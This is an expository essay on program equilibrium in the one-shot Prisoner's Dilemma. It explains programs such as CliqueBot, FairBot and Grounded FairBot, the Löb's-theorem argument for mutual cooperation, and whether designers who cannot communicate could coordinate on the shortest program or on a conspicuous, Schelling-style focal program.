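# Choosing a cooperative program without prior agreement: simplicity, salience and shared reasoning

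## Programs that read each other, and why there are too many ways to cooperate

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs a move. Economists, computer scientists and logicians study these games because mutual transparency lets self-interested players achieve outcomes they otherwise couldn't. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the textbook prediction is that both players defect, some programs cooperate with each other, and neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, say that program games can model, among other things, smart contracts, transparent institutions and AI agents with readable source code.

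But there are too many such programs, and many of them defect against one another. Designers who can talk beforehand can agree on one, but those who cannot need another way to arrive at programs that cooperate. Most theorems about cooperation assume that the designers have already chosen a pair of programs.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each programmer does best when only the other's disk is open, and both prefer two open disks to two closed ones. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) uses the same payoffs.

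| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets one more point by defecting whatever player 2 does (4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects). The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices in which neither player gains by changing her own choice alone. But both players would do better if both cooperated, because each defection gains the defector one point and takes three away from the other player.

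In the program game, each player designs a program that reads the other player's program and outputs a move. If the players submit programs p and q, player 1's move is p(q), the output of p when given the text of q, and player 2's move is q(p). The payoffs come from the same table. If a program never halted, the game would have no outcome, so theorists either allow only programs that halt or count a failure to halt as some default move, such as defection.

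A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, but the resulting moves need not be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument for defection assumes that player 2's move stays fixed when player 1 changes hers. That assumption fails when the programs read each other, because changing one program also changes what the other reads, and so can change its move.

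Several researchers developed the idea independently. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, got it from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with the code numbers of their own programs written on their foreheads. Just before the paper was printed, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Oesterheld credits Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz with the general concept of a program game.

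### Five programs

The programs below recur throughout the literature, under various names. In the pseudocode, `opp` is the other program.

```
CooperateBot(opp):
    return C

DefectBot(opp):
    return D

CliqueBot(opp):
    if text of opp = text of CliqueBot: return C
    else: return D

FairBot(opp):
    if there is a proof that opp(FairBot) = C: return C
    else: return D

GroundedFairBot(opp):
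    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return opp(GroundedFairBot)
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore the other program's source code, so if they were the only programs available, the program game would be the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Two CooperateBots are not in equilibrium, since either designer could switch to DefectBot and collect 4. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. Letting programs read each other's source code adds better equilibria, but mutual defection remains one too.

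CliqueBot is the oldest way to get a better one. When two designers both submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each designer gets 3. If one designer submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the deviating designer gets at most 1. Since 1 is less than 3, neither designer gains by deviating, which completes Tennenholtz's proof.

A program can check whether another program's text is identical to its own without containing a complete copy of itself. Howard did this by writing a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted text and continues with the same text in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in BASIC, a little under forty lines long.

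He also imagined a tournament of ten players, five with this program and five with DefectBot, in which everyone meets everyone else once. With the payoffs above, each DefectBot scores 9, one point from each of its nine games, and each CliqueBot scores 17, three points from each of four copies and one from each of five strangers. (Howard's own table paid 2 for mutual cooperation, which made the scores 9 and 13.)

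CliqueBot's weakness is that trivial differences in code prevent cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers two CliqueBots that differ only by a tiny irrelevant change, such as one extra comment. They fail each other's test and both defect. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces would split a population into types that cooperate with their own type and defect against the others, which he thought "scarcely unknown in the real world".

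A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable program texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) reject this as brittle in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because someone must decide in advance which programs belong on the list. Designers who could agree on a list would not face the problem of cooperating without prior agreement.

A better test would look at what the other program does. A program could run the other and copy its move, but two programs that both do this never finish, because each run starts another. Howard saw this regress too. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed Grounded FairBot, which avoids the regress by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. When two Grounded FairBots meet, each call either returns C immediately or runs the other program. With ε at 0.1, the chain ends after ten calls on average and goes beyond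 fifty in about one case in two hundred. The last call always returns C and every call above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

Because Grounded FairBot cooperates at random with probability ε, DefectBot earns an average of 4ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε, against it. This does not exceed the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 as long as ε is at most 2/3, so with these payoffs a pair of Grounded FairBots is a program equilibrium. Grounded FairBot is still exploitable, in the sense that it sometimes cooperates while its opponent defects.

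### FairBot against FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements about programs, no program can exploit FairBot, because every program it cooperates with also cooperates with it. It is harder to work out what two FairBots do when they meet.

The answer rests on a theorem of logic. Peano Arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. Write ⊢ P for the claim that P has a proof in that system. Since one can encode proofs as numbers, there is also a sentence inside arithmetic, □P, which is true exactly when some number encodes a proof of P. The two are easy to confuse. ⊢ P is something we assert about the system from outside, whereas □P is a sentence that can itself appear as a line in a proof. Löb's theorem connects them:

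If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if one can prove within the system that "if P has a proof, then P is true", one can prove P itself. One can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements that already have proofs. This is surprising because the conditional seems harmless for any statement. Critch uses the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If the hypothesis is false, a proof of "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" would lead to a proof of a falsehood.

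Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two FairBots with different texts. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues, who credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev, argue as follows.

1. FairBot₂ cooperates if A has a proof, and this follows from its code. So ⊢ □A → B, and in the same way ⊢ □B → A.
2. Put together, these give ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B).
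3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half. So ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Chaining step 3 to step 2 gives ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. That is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of P. So ⊢ (A and B).
6. The proofs that the FairBots search for therefore exist. Both programs find them and both cooperate.

Nearly everyone new to the problem wrongly expects the two FairBots to defect. Each cooperates only once it has a proof that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first, so both proof searches seem bound to fail and end in defection. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try the question, including himself, got it wrong at first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95 per cent of a group of about a hundred computer science graduate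 students and faculty predicted defection, when given about five minutes to discuss the question in small groups.

The proof uses one general fact about the code, the conditional in step 4, and derives the rest from self-reference, the main step in proving Löb's theorem. It doesn't require running either program, so it avoids the regress that the objection assumes, in which a transcript of one program running would have to include a transcript of the other, and so on.

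Let P be the statement "both cooperate". A standard construction in logic gives a sentence Ψ that provably holds exactly when □Ψ → P does. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has a proof, and so does □Ψ, because the system can verify any particular proof. Together these give a proof of P. This reasoning can be formalized within the system, so ⊢ □Ψ → □P. Step 4 above gives ⊢ □P → P, so ⊢ □Ψ → P. This last conditional is provably equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ has a proof. Therefore □Ψ has a proof too, and so does P. The argument ends after a few lines, so it involves no infinite regress.

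Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection looks just as consistent. Barasz and colleagues trace this to the form of FairBot's test, which makes the program cooperate if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defect otherwise. CupodBot reverses the test and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. This policy sounds more generous, but by the same kind of argument two CupodBots defect against each other, as Critch and colleagues show for bounded versions of the program.

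Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. If a designer replaces hers, the remaining FairBot cooperates only if the new program provably cooperates with it, and then she gets the same 3 as before. Otherwise FairBot defects and she gets at most 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

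FairBot as defined so far is not quite a program. No procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists, and a search through all proofs would run forever if there were none to find. FairBot(k) avoids this problem by checking only proofs of at most k symbols and defecting if it finds none, so it always halts.

The limit then affects the program's move. FairBot(k) defects even against CooperateBot if k is too small to fit the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot playing DefectBot. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is meant to show that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate once k is large enough. Levine's list of open problems includes how large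 k must be and a step of the bounded argument that still needs to be established. The difficulties increase when the designers choose different limits or proof systems.

### More equilibria than anyone can use

Tennenholtz proved a general result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. In any game, program equilibria can yield exactly those payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and that give each player at least her guaranteed minimum, the lowest payoff to which the others could hold her. The construction is CliqueBot with roles: everyone submits the same text, which assigns each player a part and punishes anyone whose text differs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed minimum is 1, so the theorem covers (3, 3), (1, 1) and many payoffs in between. It also covers a lopsided equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates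 and player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, because any other program would bring her at most 1. Equilibrium alone therefore does not determine which outcome the designers reach, let alone which program they submit.

Even if both designers settle on (3, 3) as the obvious fair outcome, they still have many programs to choose from. Imagine a thousand versions of CliqueBot, identical except for a version number in a comment. Each is in equilibrium with itself. Two designers who pick versions independently and at random have a one in a thousand chance of matching, so their expected payoff is 1.002, compared with 1 from DefectBot. A chance to revise does not help much, because after a mismatch each designer would want to switch to the other's version, and if both switch, their programs still do not match.

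The table below shows the payoff to the designer of the program in the left-hand column when different kinds of program play each other, assuming FairBot's search is long enough. The entries for FairBot against Grounded FairBot depend on a compatibility theorem that Oesterheld proved.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
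| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3ε |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3ε |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 3 | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | 3 | 3 |

No row is best in every column. A designer who expects CliqueBot should submit an exact copy of CliqueBot, and one who expects FairBot should submit a program that provably cooperates with it. Each designer's best choice therefore depends on what the other will choose. The selection problem is how designers who have made no agreement, and cannot make one, can still choose programs that cooperate with each other.

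### Three things that "convergence" can mean

It is natural to say that the two designers must converge, but the word covers at least three different conditions.

The strictest kind of match is identical text, where the two files are the same symbol for symbol, as CliqueBot requires. If the programs do not randomise, identical text guarantees that both make the same move, because both run the same computation on the same input. That move may still be defection, as it is between two DefectBots or two CupodBots.

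Two programs behave identically if they give the same output against every possible opponent, even if their texts differ. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) distinguish a program's text from the program it defines, and they consider a CliqueBot that would compare behaviour instead of text. They then turn to more limited kinds of program reasoning, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.

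Two programs can also behave identically against every opponent and still fail to cooperate with each other. This happens if both follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other program's source contains a comment", but only one of them contains a comment. When they meet, the one without a comment cooperates and gets 0, while the one with a comment defects and gets 4.

Two programs are compatible if they cooperate when they meet, even if they differ in text, in method and in how they treat other programs. Howard described two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other, though neither recognises itself. If two designers both submit P, their programs defect, and both designers would have done better if one had submitted Q.

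Two programs can each reach mutual cooperation with a third but not with each other. PrudentBot is a stricter FairBot that also requires proof that the other program defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

The designers' payoffs depend only on whether their programs are compatible. One way to achieve this is for both to submit identical text, provided that the program cooperates with its own copy. This is hard for people who have never spoken, because both must write the same file out of endlessly many equivalent ones. Two ideas could narrow the choice. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that players choose because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length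 of the shortest program that produces it in a given language.

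## The view that designers should pick the shortest program

Two strangers might settle on the shortest version of CliqueBot. If both write in the same language and both submit the shortest program that implements CliqueBot, they will submit identical text without having spoken. They could never settle on the longest version, because a designer can always make a program longer by adding a comment.

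### The rule

The job needs a definition. Call a program eligible if it always halts, makes its moves without randomising, and meets two conditions:

- It cooperates with an exact copy of itself.
- It is not exploitable: it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The rule is to submit the shortest eligible program or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphabetical order.

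With the payoffs used here, the eligible programs are exactly the non-randomising ones that sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium with their own copies. Suppose both designers submit the same program p and get 3 each. A designer who switches to another program can beat 3 only by getting 4, so her new program would have to defect while p cooperates. Such a program exists exactly when p is exploitable, so she can gain by switching only in that case. The rule also limits the loss if cooperation fails, because an eligible program never cooperates with a defector, which is the only way to get 0, and so gets at least 1 against any program.

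Both conditions are necessary. In Critch and colleagues' Python code, CooperateBot and DefectBot take two lines each. A conditional cooperator also needs a test, so it is longer than either in any ordinary language. Without the ban on exploitable programs, designers following the rule would pick CooperateBot, and each would then gain by switching to DefectBot. Without the requirement to cooperate with a copy, they would pick DefectBot and each get 1.

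FairBot(k) is eligible once k is large enough. Critch and colleagues prove both properties, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates them, on the assumption that the proof system proves only true statements. But FairBot is unlikely to be the shortest eligible program. Its printed code is only a few lines long because it calls a proof checker, the one function that Critch and colleagues leave unwritten. CliqueBot only has to obtain its own text and compare two strings. In most languages the rule would therefore probably select a CliqueBot with everything optional removed. Since CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies, designers whose versions differed even slightly would do no better than if they had guessed at random.

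### Why the shortest program is a good candidate

The main argument for the rule is that it limits how many programs a designer has to consider. There are 2^m strings of m bits, so the number of strings shorter than n bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1), or 2^n − 1. Once a designer knows of one eligible program of n bits, she has fewer than 2^n shorter candidates. There is no limit on the number of longer programs, because a comment can hold any version number.

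A shortest program also exists whenever any eligible program does, and the alphabetical tie-break ensures there is exactly one. There may not be a single "most elegant" or "most natural" program. Even without the tie-break, limiting the choice to the shortest programs would make a match much more likely. If t CliqueBots tied for shortest and each designer picked one at random, they would match with probability 1/t and expect 1 + 2/t points each. They would expect 2 points with two candidates and 1.2 with ten, compared with 1.002 for the thousand numbered versions described earlier.

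Neither designer has to know anything about the other's habits or history. In principle, each could list all strings in order of length and stop at the first eligible one.

A program of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has more than 10^2400 shorter candidates. That is too many to search, so designers would have to find the shortest eligible program by reasoning. But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program always halts, let alone whether some opponent can exploit it. The designers could settle for the shortest program that can be proved eligible within a fixed proof length. That would make the search finite, but they would also need to share a proof system and a length limit.

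*Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) gives a similar finiteness result for program games in which larger programs cost their designers more. If the cost grows without bound, every program beyond a certain size costs more than its designer could gain from it. Only finitely many programs can then appear in equilibrium, and an equilibrium always exists. In a coordination game that pays each player 1 if they choose different actions and nothing otherwise, the payoffs in the best symmetric equilibrium approach 1 as the costs shrink towards zero. However, players who cannot talk may not reach that equilibrium.

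The counting argument also has an informal version. Two people dividing a sum of money can settle on equal shares because no other division is as simple. If one proposes 53 to 47, the other can ask why not 54 to 46, and neither has a good answer. A complicated rule has many equally complicated alternatives, so a rule meant for coordination has to be simple enough to have few alternatives that are as simple. The argument is more convincing for the program game than for bargaining, because bargainers have a motive to insist that the division that favours them is the simplest, while two designers who both want (3, 3) care only about matching.

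### Simple code is easier to trust

A designer may have reason to write simple code even if she does not expect the other designer to choose the same program. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe the effect of this limit as "rewarding legible cooperation", where legible means easy to verify. If a program is tangled "spaghetti code", FairBot may fail to find a short enough proof and defect, even if the program always cooperates.

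Suppose two programs cooperate with FairBot(1000), but the shortest proof of this takes 600 symbols for one and 6,000 for the other. FairBot(1000) finds the 600-symbol proof and cooperates, so that program's designer gets 3. It cannot find the 6,000-symbol proof, so it defects, and the designer of the tangled program gets 0, which is less than she would have got with DefectBot.

The advantage extends to programs that cooperate with every legible cooperator, since FairBots cooperate with those programs too. Critch and colleagues suggest that the presence of FairBots could therefore push a whole population towards legible code, but leave the conditions for this as an open problem.

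This argument supports short proofs rather than short programs. Removing every spare character from a program often makes it hard to follow, and extra text can make verification easier. Critch and colleagues note that two FairBots would finish almost at once if the first string each tried happened to be the proof that they cooperate. A designer could arrange this by storing the proof inside the program, which makes the program longer. Legibility also gives her a reason to write clearly, but many different programs are clear enough, so it gives her no reason to choose a particular one.

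### Simplicity as a tie-breaker in repeated games

Economists have studied a preference for simple strategies since the 1980s, in a different setting. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986), two players play the same dilemma over and over for ever, each represented by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's last move determines which state comes next. The machines observe each other's moves but cannot read each other's code. Cooperating unconditionally takes one state. The "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever, takes two.

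Rubinstein measures a machine's complexity by its number of states. A player always prefers the machine with the higher average payoff, however complex it is, and prefers the one with fewer states only when the payoffs are equal.

This small preference is enough to eliminate the standard cooperative equilibria. When two grim machines meet, both cooperate for ever and neither uses its punishing state. Either player can therefore simplify its machine by deleting that state and still average 3. But once one player can no longer punish, the other can defect for ever and average 4. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, fails for the same reason. Rubinstein also requires each machine to remain optimal at every stage of play, which makes lasting mutual cooperation impossible.

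*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) analyses equilibria in which players choose their machines once, at the start. Cooperation can then survive in an odd form, which *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) describes using the payoffs in the table above. Both machines defect for many rounds before they start to cooperate, and any later deviation sends the other machine back to the beginning. The opening rounds use the punishing states, so a player can't delete those states without a loss. Those rounds also don't affect a payoff averaged over infinitely many rounds.

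The tie-breaker does eliminate the lopsided arrangement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates every other round, which gives them average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. To check that player 2 keeps to the pattern, player 1 needs a separate state for each kind of round, even though she makes the same move in both. If she merges the two states, she keeps her payoff and saves a state, but she can no longer tell when player 2 cheats. In general, whenever one player repeats a move, the other must repeat hers too.

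Without the tie-breaker, the possible equilibrium payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). With it, only two line segments remain, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1). This rules out most of the region but not mutual defection, at (1, 1). The reduction also depends on the exact assumptions. Hernández and Solan prove that if each state slightly reduces a player's payoff and players may choose their machines at random, every payoff pair in the region that gives both players more than 1 is again possible in equilibrium.

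Rubinstein's tie-breaker, applied to the program game with text length in place of states, preserves the CliqueBot equilibrium but not the FairBot one. A designer facing CliqueBot won't shorten her own copy, because the programs would no longer match. But if she faces FairBot, she can replace her own FairBot with the much shorter CooperateBot and still get 3. The other designer would then rather have submitted DefectBot.

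In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, Chen (2010) assumes more cautious players, who simplify only if the result is still an equilibrium. Chen calls an equilibrium that nobody can simplify in this way a lean equilibrium. Two grim machines form a lean equilibrium, because the only simpler machine that still averages 3 always cooperates, and the other player would gain by defecting against it. For the same reason, a cautious designer would not replace FairBot with CooperateBot.

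The shortest-program rule is closer to Chen's version, since it allows shortening only among programs that sustain an equilibrium. But two machines that always defect are also a lean equilibrium. The rule needs its explicit requirement that a program cooperate with its copy to exclude such programs. The motive also differs, because Rubinstein's players benefit from having simpler machines to maintain, while a designer who follows the rule benefits from a short program only if the other designer chooses the same one.

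### What exactly to minimise

Rubinstein calls the state count "very naive" and mentions that other measures might account for transitions between states. The choice of measure can determine which equilibria survive. One of Chen's measures excludes "threat states", which a machine never leaves and in which it holds the other player to her guaranteed minimum payoff. On that measure, grim and unconditional cooperation both have a complexity of one. Deleting the punishment therefore doesn't reduce complexity, and the grim pair remains an equilibrium even under Rubinstein's tie-breaker.

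Designers of programs have at least four things they could minimise, and the results differ.

The rule as stated minimises the length of **the program's text**. Of the four options, only this one leads directly to identical files, but which program is shortest then depends on the programming language.

A designer could ignore how the program is written and look for the simplest behaviour, meaning the pattern of responses to opponents. Counting an automaton's states roughly measures this kind of simplicity. But whether a program cooperates with its own copy depends on its text as well as its behaviour. For example, "Cooperate only with the program whose text is T" is a simple pattern if T is short, but a program that follows it cooperates with its own copy only if its own text is T.

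Simplicity can also be measured by how easy the **proof of cooperation** is, which is the measure relevant to FairBot. On its own, this measure favours CooperateBot, whose cooperation is about as easy to prove as possible, so designers would still need the ban on exploitable programs.

Designers could compare programs by the length of their plain-language descriptions. FairBot's description, "Cooperate if you can prove that the other program will", is a short sentence, although its code includes an entire proof checker. Two people are more likely to think of the same sentence than of the same code. But many incompatible CliqueBots fit the description "cooperate only with exact copies of yourself", so a short description is useful mainly for programs like FairBot, which can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own.

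### What the view needs to be true

Either the designers must measure length in the same language, or the same program must be shortest in every language they might use. They must also use the same criteria to decide which programs are eligible. A designer who checks her program against only a few familiar opponents could choose a shorter program that can be exploited.

The designers must then find the shortest eligible program. Suppose it is a CliqueBot and each designer independently has a 90 per cent chance of identifying it. Both will succeed 81 per cent of the time. If programs chosen by mistake never cooperate, each designer scores 2.62 points on average.

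Finally, each designer needs a reason to think the other is also looking for the shortest program. Suppose one designer believes that the other will follow the rule with probability r and will otherwise submit FairBot. Submitting the shortest CliqueBot then earns her 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, on average. Submitting FairBot earns her r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. She does better by following the rule only if r is greater than one half.

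## The view that designers should pick the most conspicuous program

Two designers may be unable to work out which eligible program is shortest, but both may already know a famous one. If each submits it because she expects the other to do the same, they match without searching or measuring length. The program has to cooperate with its own copy, and each designer has to expect the other to choose it, but it need not be the shortest or the best written.

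### Schelling's focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. He imagines a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place that each expects the other to pick. Schelling writes that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key", and the key can be almost anything, including analogy, symmetry, precedent, an accident of layout, or what the two know about each other.

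A conspicuous option can be useless if there are several like it. The couple can't count on meeting at the lost-and-found desk if the store has three. Schelling tested this informally by giving people maps and asking where they would go to meet a partner. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house, so any two of them would have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Three equally famous versions of CliqueBot would leave designers guessing, just as a tie for the shortest program would.

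Simplicity is one way for an option to be unique. When Schelling asked people to write down a positive number that others would also write, two-fifths of them chose 1. He thought this was because many numbers are popular favourites but only one is the smallest. The shortest eligible program stands out in the same way, so it is a possible focal point, but so is a famous longer program. A designer who knows both has to guess whether the other designer will choose by length or by fame.

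Schelling believed that rational players ought to use such clues, since players following a theory of rational play that ignores them would do worse than ordinary people. Sugden reconstructs the reasoning in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Each player sees that they both need a common clue, looks for one, and uses the most obvious one she finds, without asking whether it is a good reason in itself.

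Sugden illustrates this with a problem from the philosopher David Gauthier. Two people have agreed to meet off a train from Leicester to London, then realise that two trains arrive at the same time at different stations. Neither cares which station they use, but both know that the Midland company runs more trains on the route, so both choose the Midland train. The other Midland trains don't affect anyone's payoff and matter only because both people know about them. In *Finding the key*, Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006) argue that Schelling's account is a sound theory of how rational players coordinate, although it does not deduce their choices the way classical game theory does.

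Janssen (1998), in *Focal Points*, takes an objection to this reasoning from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Two players choosing between two stations would also meet if they both chose the one that doesn't stand out. Precedent has the same weakness, because after one successful meeting, "go to the same station" and "go to the other station" would both guarantee another. With three or more stations, only the instruction to repeat the last choice identifies a single place. The objection therefore has little force for programs, since "submit the famous one" may identify a single file, while endlessly many files fit "submit one that nobody has heard of".

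### What later theories predict

Schelling left open how players find the clue and how far they reason about each other. Janssen describes three kinds of salience that the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden distinguished in the 1990s. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to her mind first. It has secondary salience if she expects it to come to the other player's mind first. Under Schelling salience, she looks for a selection rule that would probably produce a match if both players followed it, and then follows that rule.

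The three kinds of salience can lead a designer to different programs. A logician who has just read about FairBot will think of FairBot first. If she knows the other designer is an economist, she may expect him to think of CliqueBot. If both look for a rule that leaves little room for choice, such as "take the earliest complete program in print", they could arrive at Howard's 1988 BASIC listing, which neither had thought of at first.

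Level-k theory develops the idea of secondary salience. A level-0 player follows her first inclination, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a game where players only have to match, level-1 players pick the most common first inclination and all higher levels pick it too, so the theory predicts that whatever has primary salience will spread.

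In the program game, the best reply to a mixture of programs may differ from the most common program. Suppose that 40 per cent of level-0 designers submit DefectBot, 30 per cent FairBot, 20 per cent one standard CliqueBot and 10 per cent CooperateBot. Against this mixture FairBot earns 1.8 on average, the standard CliqueBot 1.7, DefectBot 1.3 and CooperateBot 1.2. A level-1 designer therefore submits FairBot, although DefectBot is the most common choice at level 0.

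A level-2 designer who is certain of meeting FairBot would also earn 3 with CooperateBot. If she chose it, level 3 would reply with DefectBot. Cognitive hierarchy theory, a relative of level-k, avoids this problem because each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. A designer would therefore still expect to meet some DefectBots and would prefer FairBot to CooperateBot. The problem never arises with CliqueBot, because only an exact copy earns 3 against it.

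Researchers have not settled whether people reason in levels at all. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared cognitive hierarchy theory with team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do as a pair. Its two experiments favoured different theories.

Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, separates the game from each player's private description of it. In her description the strategies carry labels, and a partly random process determines which label goes with which strategy. She chooses a rule that picks a label for every description she might have, rather than choosing a strategy directly. Sugden evaluates these rules by how well the players do together.

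Suppose that each designer regards one version of CliqueBot as "the standard one" and follows the rule of submitting it. The rule always works if both designers learned the standard from the same textbook, because they then submit the same version. If each designer attached the label independently to one of a thousand versions, the rule is no better than a random guess. More generally, if their labels agree with probability q, each designer expects 1 + 2q points, or 2.4 when q is 0.7. The theory predicts that success depends on how closely the designers' labels are correlated, whatever the labels are.

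Michael Bacharach's theory of variable frames, which Janssen also describes, starts from what players notice. In one example, two players each choose one of ten wooden blocks, and they win a prize if they choose the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which a player might not notice.

A player who sees only the colours cannot tell the two yellow blocks apart, so the best she can do is pick one at random. If both players do this, they match half the time. A player who notices the grain can instead pick the wavy block. Let v be the probability that the other player has noticed the grain too. If everyone who notices it picks the wavy block, she matches with probability v by doing the same. She should therefore choose it if v is greater than one half, and otherwise pick a yellow block like everyone else.

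The same calculation applies to programs. Suppose a widely read textbook prints two versions of CliqueBot side by side and gives no reason to prefer either. A third version, in a specialist repository, comes with a computer-checked proof. If both designers pick at random from the textbook, each expects 2 points. If designers who know the third version submit it, each expects 1 + 2v points, where v is the chance that the other designer knows it too. This exceeds 2 only if v is above one half. The proof makes the third version better, but that helps the designers coordinate only if both are likely to know about it.

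The theory doesn't explain why some features come to mind more readily than others. Janssen points out that researchers can use it to explain almost any choice after the fact, unless they can measure how readily a feature comes to mind separately from the choices people make.

### How a published program becomes conspicuous

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* distinguishes payoff-based focal points, which stand out because of what the players would earn, from label-based ones, which stand out for other reasons, such as precedent. Payoffs can lead both designers to mutual cooperation, but not to a particular cooperative program, because two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 each, as do two FairBots and two Grounded FairBots. To choose among these, designers need labels, and the most obvious ones come from the programs' history.

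Schelling thought that precedent often has far more influence than its logic justifies. One strike settlement sets the pattern for the next, even when circumstances differ, because nobody can find an equally obvious alternative. In bargaining, a precedent may hurt one side, which then has a reason to resist it. Designers who both want (3, 3) have no such reason, so precedent should work better for them.

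A published design can have a name, a first paper, reference code and a proof, all of which a private design lacks. The name helps designers remember the design and look it up, and the first paper makes "the original version" a meaningful description. Designers can copy the reference code, and the proof shows them that the program can't be exploited. Each of these also gives a designer some reason to think that others will have come across the design.

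The existing programs have these features only in part. Versions by McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz could each count as the original CliqueBot. FairBot is also called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and its published Python version leaves out the proof checker, so anyone who wants to submit "the published FairBot" would still have to write most of the program.

Shared sources could nevertheless bring the same few designs to many people's minds. If two designers learned from the same textbook, they will tend to think of the same programs, which is primary salience. If each knows that the other used that textbook, each can also predict what the other will think of. If the textbook recommends one program, both have a rule to follow. Schelling compares this kind of signal to a notice on the department store's wall telling people who get separated to meet at the information booth.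 The couple do not have to think the booth is a good choice, as long as both can see the notice.

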